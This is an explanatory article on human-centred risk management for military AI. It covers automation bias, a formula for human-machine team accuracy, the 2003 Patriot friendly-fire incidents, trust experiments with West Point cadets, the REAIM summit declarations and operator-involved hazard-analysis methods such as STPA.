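# Human-centred risk management for AI in defence systems

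## What does human-centred risk management mean for military AI?

Human-centred risk management for military AI is a way of finding, judging and reducing the dangers of the AI systems that armed forces use. It differs from other approaches in the role it gives operators, the people who use an AI system in a military task or act directly on its output. Assessors treat operators as part of what they are assessing and also involve them in the assessment, from the first statement of the system's purpose until the system leaves service. The approach draws on safety engineering, decades of research into how people work with machines, and ethical principles that defence ministries and diplomats have published since 2020. Most of the public material comes from the United States, the United Kingdom and European bodies. Outsiders know much less about how China or Russia handles the same risks, so general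 statements about "armed forces" in this field mostly describe Western forces and their partners.

### Four kinds of military AI

Most of the current worry about AI in defence concerns machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such a program can do badly on inputs unlike its examples, and even its makers may be unable to explain a given output. *Responsible by Design* (2025) describes both weaknesses. It is the report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body that the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023. The following examples come from the report's table of military uses of AI as of 2025.

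Target recognition software finds and labels objects in sensor data. Ukraine flies cheap commercial drones whose software identifies and locates enemy positions in real time, even where satellite navigation fails. Decision-support systems give people information or recommendations to use in making decisions. NATO bought one, the Maven Smart System, from Palantir for command and control. Autonomous vehicles and weapons move or attack without a person directing each step. They predate the current excitement about AI, as more than 40 states have deployed close-in weapon systems since the 1980s. These are ship-mounted guns that can detect and destroy incoming missiles by themselves. Militaries also use AI for administrative work. The British Ministry of Defence uses it to check the medical records of people who apply to join, where a mistake may deny someone a career but is unlikely to kill anyone.

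A system's type is only a rough guide to its risk. The Commission suggests looking at four properties: how far the use differs from civilian uses, whether a failure could kill people or wreck a mission, how heavily the system depends on machine learning, and whether its errors can spread to other systems. The recruiting tool is low-risk by these measures, while a recognition program that feeds labels into a decision-support system rates high on all four, even though it isn't attached to a weapon.

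### Once round the risk cycle

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Risk management is a repeating cycle of five steps: identify, assess, reduce, accept and monitor. An invented case illustrates each step.

Suppose an army wants software that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. An operator looks at each label and passes the military ones to the staff who plan strikes. Before the army buys anything, operators who have flown winter patrols point out that farm lorries with snow on their tarpaulins look much like army trucks from above. The developer checks the training images and finds hardly any snow in them. In this identification step, the hazard is snow cover and the harm is an attack on civilians.

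To assess the risk, the army runs trials. In summer daylight the software labels 2 of every 100 civilian lorries as military, and the operators catch four out of five of those mistakes, so 0.4 wrong labels per 100 lorries get through. In snow the software mislabels 10 of every 100, and operators near the end of a night shift catch only half of those, so 5 get through. The software's error rate is five times higher, but the error rate of the human-machine team, meaning the operators and the AI system assessed together, is more than twelve times higher. Operators may catch a smaller share of mistakes partly because they are tired and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking. The army wants its operators to have calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Here that means trusting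 the software less in snow than in summer daylight.

Several measures then reduce the risk. The developer retrains the software on winter images. The army shortens night shifts and requires a second source of information before operators pass on any label from a snowy scene. It also excludes falling snow from the system's operating limits, the conditions for which it was designed and tested (also called the operational design domain). In new trials within these limits, the software mislabels four lorries in every 100, and the operators catch three of those errors and miss one. The risk that remains after safeguards are in place is called the residual risk.

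A risk owner must decide whether one in a hundred is tolerable, given what the second source can be expected to catch and what the army gains from the system. The risk owner has the authority to accept a residual risk and is accountable for it by name. They receive the evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The stated use matters as much as the evidence, since a case for labelling vehicles on clear winter nights does not justify using the system in a blizzard. The owner can refuse the risk or accept it for one season only. The directive JSP 936 governs who may make these decisions in Britain, and the military's safety standards do so in the United States.

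Monitoring begins when the system enters service. Operators log every label they overrule, and in March the number rises because mud has replaced the snow and the software's training data included little of either. The army then returns to the first step, and it will repeat the steps many times over the system's life. The Commission, following a framework from the engineering body IEEE, divides that life into nine stages, from the period before development to reuse or retirement.

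### What "human-centred" adds

In the lorry case, an ordinary engineering assessment could have measured the software's error rates without an operator present, but not the figure that matters to a lorry driver. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) describes human-centred AI as AI that developers make for and with people. It treats the person and the AI as one joint system whose performance depends on how well they complement each other. Xu writes about AI in general, and the joint system is a conceptual framework with no measured military result behind it. But armed forces would recognise the problems Xu lists from earlier automation: operators who lose track of the situation, whose manual skills fade, or who are so far "out of the loop" that they cannot take over when they must.

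Xu reports that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and others worry that people who think of an AI as a teammate may give up control over it. Xu answers that a person must keep the leading role and the final authority. Risk assessors don't need to decide whether an AI is a teammate. They can test it together with its operator, just as they can test a lorry together with its driver.

Operators also take part in the assessment because they know things that nobody else involved knows, such as the snow conditions in the invented case. Their knowledge is more useful while the army is still writing requirements, when it can change the training data, than after delivery, when it may only add a warning to the manual. The Commission calls operators' feedback from real conditions vital for refining a system, but in its account of roles, commanders turn priorities into requirements and operators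 contribute mainly through use. Human-centred risk management also calls for operators' input while the requirements are being written.

The assessment should also cover how the system affects its operators, including their workload and accountability. A check that works at ten labels an hour may be worthless at two hundred. As GC REAIM points out, combatants and operators who use AI remain criminally liable as individuals for war crimes, and a court must still establish what the person knew and intended. A design that leaves operators too little time or information to disagree with the system's output therefore endangers them as well as the people on the ground.

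The Commission is not quite consistent about who should be responsible. One of its guiding principles is that ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions should stay with "human operators". Taken literally, this makes operators ultimately responsible even though they have the least say over the data, the screen layout and the shift roster. The Commission's chapter on accountability is more convincing because it spreads responsibility over the many people who order, build, command and use a system. Naming a risk owner is one practical way to ensure that a specific person remains accountable when responsibility is shared this widely.

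### Why a human approval is only one safeguard

Many people take "human-centred" to mean that a person must approve each output before anything happens. That can be a good safeguard, but it can also fail. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, recount allegations that a US strike on a school in the Iran war relied on out-of-date data, that an algorithm identified the target, and that human oversight did not catch the error. The public record may change, but if the allegations are right, the approval step existed and did not help. A person looking at a screen has little chance of noticing that the data behind it is out of date. A limit on the age of target data, or a second source, would have had a better chance of catching the error.

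GC REAIM describes the general worry as people becoming "mere rubber stampers" for systems too fast and complex to question. It also notes that armed forces have long used weapons that run with little or no real-time human oversight. When a ship's gun fires at a missile that is seconds away, nobody approves each shot. Human judgement still governs the gun, but people exercise most of it beforehand. Commanders decide when to switch the gun to automatic and in which direction it may fire, and the navy has already trained the crew and tested the gun for that situation.

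Human approval is still necessary. Cole and Wilkinson also cite a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. A risk assessment has to establish which errors an approving person could realistically catch and which other safeguard deals with the rest.

### Two readings of "AI-integrated risk management"

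The phrase "AI-integrated risk management" has two meanings in this field. It can mean that people manage the risk from AI in a weapon, a vehicle or headquarters software, which is the main subject here and covers the lorry case. It can also mean using AI to manage risk, as when an analyst asks a language model to draft a list of hazards or a laboratory uses AI to speed up testing. GC REAIM's table includes a real example of this second meaning: the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tests defence platforms virtually, with AI and digital copies of the equipment, before anyone builds a prototype. The two meanings overlap when someone relies on the AI's output. If the AI that drafts the hazard list leaves out the snow, that omission becomes a hazard of the system under review.

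### Where the idea comes from

The oldest root of human-centred risk management is the practice of designing machines around their users, which developed separately from AI. According to Xu, people adapted to machines through selection and training until the Second World War, after which designers began to fit machines to people. Defence procurement developed this approach into human factors integration (called human systems integration in the US), which builds staffing, training, workload and interface needs into system design. An early version, the US Army's MANPRINT programme of the 1980s, was meant to make project managers ask how many soldiers new equipment would need, and with what skills and training, before the design was fixed. Human-centred risk management has mainly inherited this practice of considering people's needs early in design.

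Ethical principles came later and had a different origin. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI, which say its use should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The British Ministry of Defence followed in June 2022 with human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Human-centricity means that the ministry's people must consider a system's good and bad effects on human beings over its whole life. This covers civilians as well as operators, so it is broader than the human factors tradition, but it is also vaguer, and a project manager cannot test a system against it. In January 2026 a US strategy shifted the emphasis to speed.

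Two European documents from 2025 were attempts to bring principles closer to engineering practice. One, the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), published in May, has a chapter on human factors requirements and proposes an acquisition process that includes an evaluation of residual risk. Ten of its sixteen named authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA, and three work for defence ministries. The agency offers it as material to consider. The document recommends that Europe develop an AI risk management framework for defence, which suggests that no satisfactory common one existed.

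The Global Commission's report followed in September. Its central idea, "responsibility by design", is that developers and armed forces should build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage and maintain it throughout the system's life, and that the military organisation around the software needs designing as much as the software does. The report's guiding principles include compliance with international law, structured development and testing, and institutional support for the individuals involved, through continuous training and design features that help them understand what the system is doing. This support matters to both the ethical and the human factors traditions, because operators can hardly exercise the judgement that ethical principles require if their organisation has not given them the time and training to do so.

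### What the 2026 summit added

The Commission grew out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, where 58 states endorsed a Call to Action. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, where 63 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action. Five regional consultations followed in 2025. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Afina found that participants had moved on from exploring principles to asking for practical tools. They worked through the purchase and use of military AI in a fictional scenario, which highlighted how much accountability depends on practical details such as user interfaces, purchasing guidelines and documentation. The central question of the third summit, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, was likewise how to translate principles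 into operational practice, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026).

The resulting text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), is a step forward for operators. It invites states to involve relevant personnel actively in development and testing, and to give operators a structured period of familiarisation before they use a system in operations. It lists training and fatigue among the factors that should determine how much human involvement is appropriate. Under the text, states should limit each system to the defined uses for which they have tested it, keep audit trails and report incidents. It also covers the risk cycle by requesting risk assessments before deployment and regular updates as systems and threats change.

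The provisions are not binding, and their wording varies in strength. States are to "ensure" that personnel take part in development and testing, but only to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command.

Support has also shrunk. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. China did not sign, nor did the United States, which had endorsed the earlier text. Delegates attributed some of the hesitation to strained relations between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them alone. Afina, who advised on the process, said that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by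 Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 endorsers, which suggests that ten joined after the summit, but the United States and China are not among them. Part of the discussion may be moving to the United Nations. Many states said in Afina's consultations that they prefer to deliberate there, and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that recent UN discussions have added a new forum on the subject.

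Britain signed, but eight months later Cole and Wilkinson were still urging its government, which plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, to invest in guardrails such as mandatory testing. The text leaves much open, even for a government that signs in good faith. "Relevant personnel" could mean test engineers or staff officers, so a state could follow every paragraph without any operator seeing a risk assessment. The text also does not require anyone to sign off on the residual risk.

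## Why does an AI system's accuracy not tell you its risk?

An AI system's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are correct. Its risk also depends on what operators do with those outputs and how much harm the remaining mistakes cause, so the more accurate of two systems can be the more dangerous. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), the record of a session at the Seoul summit, gives the example of a system whose AI is 95% reliable but whose operator struggles to correct its errors. In use, that system may be significantly less reliable than one whose AI is only 90% reliable but works better with its operator.

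The comparison is a thought experiment, not the result of a trial, and measuring this trade-off is an open problem, according to the paper. Helmer, of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, adds that many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors. Helmer says developers don't effectively test whether people do this, and often ignore the chance that a person will overrule a correct output.

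### A formula for the human-machine team

Simple arithmetic shows how the 90% system can come out ahead. Let p be the AI's accuracy, o the share of its correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides, and c the share of its errors that the operator corrects. Then:

team success = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)c

Here p(1 − o) is the share of outputs that were correct and stayed correct, and (1 − p)c is the share that the operator corrected.

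The following values are illustrative. Suppose the operators of the 95% system override 2% of its correct outputs and catch 20% of its errors. Team success is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.941. Suppose the operators of the 90% system override 1% of its correct outputs and catch 70% of its errors. Team success is then 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.961. For every 1,000 outputs, the figures look like this:

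| Per 1,000 outputs | 95% system | 90% system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 50 | 100 |
| Errors the operators correct | 10 | 70 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 30 |
| Correct outputs the operators override | 19 | 9 |
| Mistakes by the team | 59 | 39 |

To draw level, the operators of the 95% system would have to catch 60% of its errors instead of 20%.

The team using the 95% system also does slightly worse than the AI would alone, because the operators correct 10 wrong outputs and spoil 19 correct ones. Operators raise the success rate only when c/o exceeds p/(1 − p), where c is the share of errors they correct, o is the share of correct outputs they override, and p is the AI's accuracy. A more accurate AI is therefore harder for a person to improve on, since the ratio they must exceed is 9 for a 90% system, 19 for a 95% system and 99 for a 99% system. An operator who overrides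 one in a hundred correct outputs from a 99% system has to correct 99% of its errors just to match the AI's own success rate.

### What the formula leaves out

The 95% system may still need its operators even though they lower its success rate, because the formula counts all mistakes as equal. Suppose a missed error does ten times as much harm as the rejection of a correct output. Per 1,000 outputs, the AI alone makes 50 errors, which do 50 × 10 = 500 units of harm. If operators check the outputs, they miss 40 errors and reject 19 correct outputs, which reduces the harm to 40 × 10 + 19 = 419 units. A proper assessment therefore counts each kind of mistake separately and weights it by its severity.

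The values of c and o also change with conditions. In the lorry case, c was lower on snowy night shifts. Both can also change with p. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Someone who has seen hundreds of correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully. If a developer raises p from 0.90 to 0.95 and c falls from 0.70 to 0.20 as a result, team success drops from 0.961 to about 0.951, with o unchanged at 0.01.

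The formula is also too simple for some tasks. An operator may spot a wrong label and replace it with another wrong one. When several operators check the same output, the formula does not account for the possibility that one fault misleads them all, which mattered in Iraq in 2003.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's software classified objects on its radar by criteria that engineers had programmed, without machine learning. But its crews, like people who use newer target recognition software, had to judge quickly from a screen whether a machine had labelled something correctly.

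*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a personal account of the Patriot air defence system by an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more can confuse a radar. Hawley writes that he warned against relying on automatic mode in 1992, but that the army was too pleased with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War to listen.

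In 2003 Patriot crews were tasked with stopping Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On the night of 22–23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

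The RAF's board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave its crew no warning. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had no view of the wider airspace and could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

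Training made matters worse. The army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practised recognising generic threats but had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the system would probably have reclassified it. The army acknowledged in a briefing that Patriot's control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

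US Central Command, which ran the war, did its own investigation and blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder for the misidentification. It found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings don't contradict this, but they are more useful for managing risk, because replacing one transponder would have left the same broad criteria and training in place when the next aircraft's IFF failed.

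After the Tornado was shot down, Hawley recounts, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This safeguard failed on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account. A Patriot battery reported an F/A-18 to its command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre designated it as one. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered a launch, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

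Hawley gives a different account of the end. He writes that the officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer did not know or had forgotten under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley also thinks that the false missile track came from radar interference, not a misread aircraft, and that the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18 when it found no missile. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken a plane for a missile, so the public record does not settle whether he is right. If interference was the cause, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a real missile, since the same fault could have misled them all. The standby rule was meant to raise c in the formula by giving people a second look, but it could only work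 if the person giving the order knew what the order would do.

In a third incident, a US Air Force F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

### How accurate was Patriot?

A system's measured accuracy depends on which events one counts. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed all nine. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so the board estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two fatal errors in millions of observations would be a tiny error rate, but two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against allies. Hawley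 called that 18% rate unacceptable in a report for the Army Research Laboratory.

Both figures can be true because friendly aircraft were so much more common than enemy missiles. The board put the ratio at about 4,000 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the software had wrongly flagged one sortie in every 1,000 as a missile. It would have produced 41 false alarms alongside nine real attacks, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong more than four times out of five. An accuracy figure from a test range with equal numbers of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles would not have shown this high proportion of false alarms.

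### What changed afterwards

The quickest and bluntest change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this removed Patriot from combat, but luckily no more missiles came.

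According to its 2004 statement, the army later gave battalion command posts satellite radio links and improved the software that identifies and classifies objects. The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed IFF problems that training exercises had repeatedly exposed. It also thought that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

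In 2017, Hawley found that the army had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching trainees how to question a classification. But training was not much longer than before, and the army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require of its operators.

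Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes how Hawley's laboratory traced the crews' failings mostly to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Some of these problems extend beyond Patriot. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that investigators again pointed to a lack of joint training after the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024.

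### What experiments show about automation bias

Inquiries can explain how an error got past a particular crew, but they can't measure how often crews miss errors. Experiments can, although their figures need careful reading because researchers don't all count the same cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. When only two answers are possible, over-reliance is 1 − c and under-reliance is o. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance across all tasks in which the AI was wrong, as the formula requires. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures it only across tasks in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. Because this leaves out people who made the AI's mistake by themselves, figures from the two methods are not interchangeable.

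Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an early large experiment on a national-security task. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

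People were more likely to switch when they heard that the source had been tested extensively. Automation bias also varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the test questions about AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main results come from the easier images, which showed enough of the aircraft for participants to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of 516 trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0% of 1,592.

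Those percentages understate automation bias because they include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rate was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after a statistical adjustment for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and skill at the task. These rates are still not values of 1 − c, because they count only people who changed their answer and not those who had already made the same mistake as the AI.

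It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their model, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they would follow bad advice, which counts against the idea that general knowledge of AI protected the cadets. The difference may also arise because West Point selects its students, or because the cadets took the survey three years after the public did.

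The cadets paid more attention than the public to what they were told about testing. They switched after 8.5% of recommendations from sources described as extensively tested and 4.6% from sources still in testing, while the public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response looks like calibrated trust, which would be useful with a real system. It didn't help them in the experiment, because the "extensively tested" sources were no more likely to be right.

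### When people ignore good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct AI advice much more often than they followed incorrect advice. They put this "algorithm aversion" at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Both figures are probably much too high, because the researchers seem to have counted every trial in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, even when the participant's first answer was already right. The AI's advice would have been correct in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, so 229 rejections would mean that they rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. In the practice rounds, they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly without advice, so in most of the trials counted as rejections they probably agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from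 confidence in one's first answer.

Rejecting correct advice from a system can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. The deadly mistake was a case of o in the formula. Training operators only to be suspicious of AI would make such mistakes more likely.

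The way a system presents its advice can affect both c and o. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interface design, people who could see how confident the AI was relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But in *From Text to Trust*, giving people a language model's analysis of another AI's recommendations did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on that AI, whether they saw the analysis all at once or in steps. Neither study involved military tasks, so armed forces can use them to decide what to test, but not to predict how a targeting team would respond.

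### From survey respondents to trained crews

Experiments with the public can show that a bias exists and what makes it stronger, but they can't supply values of c and o for a trained crew. The cadets, for example, followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. They are an imperfect stand-in for operators too, because they were answering a survey of about 12 minutes for a small course bonus, and no one's life depended on the result. The survey also tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they miss a threat when the system gives no alert.

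The AI in the study was also much less accurate than the systems armed forces hope to use. The researchers randomised its advice, so it was wrong about half the time. The 2016 review suggests that people check more accurate systems less carefully, so a crew that uses a 95% reliable system every day might miss a larger share of its errors than the cadets did.

Training does not always help either. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, and that training had taught the crew to trust the system. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces should shift their attention from the model's reliability to how well it fits the thinking of the team that uses it. To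 quantify that fit, an army has to measure p, c and o together, with its own operators under a realistic workload, and it will usually have only a few dozen operators to test.

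## How do operators help to find what could go wrong?

Operators help to find hazards by telling analysts how they actually do a job, what disrupts it, and what they would do if a machine misled them. An army needs this information before it tests a system, because testers will measure how often a crew catches errors in snow only if someone has identified snow as a possible problem.

The methods range from a list of questions that the team answers at the start of a project to structured analyses that take weeks. Most let the organisation decide whether operators take part, so an army can follow one of these methods and still miss what its operators know.

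### Who takes part, and when

The usual advice is to start the analysis early. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, recommend beginning when a system is only a concept, because design flaws are expensive to correct late in development. The AI Knowledge Tree is a training website created with Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's (MOD's) research laboratory. Its *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?* similarly says that project teams should begin in the discovery phase and return to the assessment throughout the project. An army that buys a finished product has missed the design stage, but it can still do the analysis before it signs the contract, when it can ask for changes or decide not to buy.

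Leveson and Thomas suggest a small team with different kinds of expertise, such as software, operations and maintenance. Personalities matter too. A system's designers know most about it, but they may take the exercise as criticism and argue that a dangerous action is impossible or that they have already dealt with it. Testers make good members because they rarely assume that the requirements are right. A facilitator who knows the method runs the process and doesn't need to know the system.

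The handbook describes one such team, at a factory that was introducing a highly automated process. Its eight members came from integration, engineering, operations and maintenance, and the facilitator was a master's student. They spent about 300 person-hours over three weeks. The whole group met only twice, for under three hours each time, and the facilitator did the rest through individual work and small meetings with the relevant experts.

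Everyone on that team was a lead or an expert in their field. An army that did the same might recruit only its best instructors, who can cope with a display that would be too hard for a tired beginner. Its team should also include people who have just finished training and people who work the worst shifts.

Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance*, set out what an interviewer might ask. They wrote the protocol for a laboratory at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. The interviewee answers some questions in advance and sends background documents. The interview then has four phases:

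- Understand: the interviewer establishes what problem the AI should solve, how the work flows and where people come into contact with the system.
- Identify: the interviewee names the concerns they already have.
- Discover: the interviewer shows them a map of common AI problems and, where possible, similar past cases.
- Prioritise: they rate how severe and how likely the consequences are, now and at deployment.

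Ward and colleagues recommend spreading the interview over at least two sessions, and ideally three, with time between them to digest the answers. The phases are in a sensible order, because people describe their own worries before a ready-made list can steer them. But the interviewee is the "stakeholder" who brought the project to the laboratory, and that person may never have operated a similar system. An army would have to interview operators separately. It would probably learn more by asking about particular events ("When did you last lose the signal, and what did you do next?") than by asking for a list of risks.

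### The British five-question primer

British project teams can start with a shorter exercise. It comes from the second part of JSP 936, the MOD's AI directive, which AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936* page describes as not currently available to the public. The website does reproduce the five questions, though. Minutes that the MOD (2024) published of its AI Ethics Advisory Panel describe them as part of an initial triage, in which a team identifies possible benefits, ethical risks and safeguards. The questions are:

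1. What are you trying to achieve? The team describes the purpose of the system and any human decisions that it will replace, support or inform.
2. Why are you using AI? The team compares AI with the existing approach and with other alternatives.
3. Who might be impacted and how? The answer covers direct and indirect effects, good and bad, intended and unintended, over the system's whole life.
4. Where is the capability likely to be used? For a military system, this includes the physical environment, the types of mission, the other systems it must work with, the characteristics of its users and the time pressure on them.
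5. How might the system fail, and what would the likely consequences be? The team considers human and technical failures, misuse, and the effect of not using the system at all.

A team records what it knows in an evidence log and notes where it needs help, so it doesn't have to answer everything at once. Under the guidance, teams should also consider the ethical risks of the activity without AI and the downsides of not deploying the system. This makes the comparison fairer, since a strike that a person plans without software can also kill the wrong people.

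Operators can contribute most to the fourth and fifth questions. But the guidance suggests identifying stakeholders after the team has answered all five, so engineers may describe the time pressure on operators before meeting any of them. A team can easily avoid this by treating its early answers as a draft and revisiting those two questions with operators.

For the stakeholder step, AI Knowledge Tree's *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?* lists six groups. Creators build, buy and maintain the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, while executors make decisions informed by it. Decision subjects are the people those decisions affect, and data subjects are the people whose data was used to train the system. Examiners test, audit or investigate it.

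The British distinction between operators and executors is useful, although both are operators in the wider sense. In the lorry case, the person who checks the labels may know that a label came from a blurred image, while the officer who plans the strike may see only the word "military". Interviewing both would reveal this difference in what they know. Some decision subjects cannot be reached, such as enemy combatants and often civilians near the fighting, so somebody else has to represent their interests.

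One of the AI Knowledge Tree's training cases shows how the choice of participants can hide a hazard. A team assesses a helmet whose internal sensors link the wearer to an AI system. The sensors did not work for people who had both freckles and red hair. The testers discovered this quickly, and such people then largely disappeared from the test data. Nobody raised the problem, and it emerged "almost as an afterthought" during the ethical assessment. A team that interviewed only successful users would have missed it. Analysts should therefore record who dropped out of a trial and why, and interview some of them.

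### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by listing a system's components and working out how each could fail and what would follow. This method can miss accidents in which every component works as intended. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a US Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as the test plan required. The aircraft's software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot and the software both did what they were supposed to do, but apparently nobody knew about the substitution rule.

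Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to look for hazards of this kind. A team works through four steps:

1. It names the losses it wants to prevent, such as the death of friendly troops, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. It takes each command in turn and asks when it would be unsafe to give it, not to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
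4. It works out why each unsafe command might occur, or why people or machines might not carry out a safe one.

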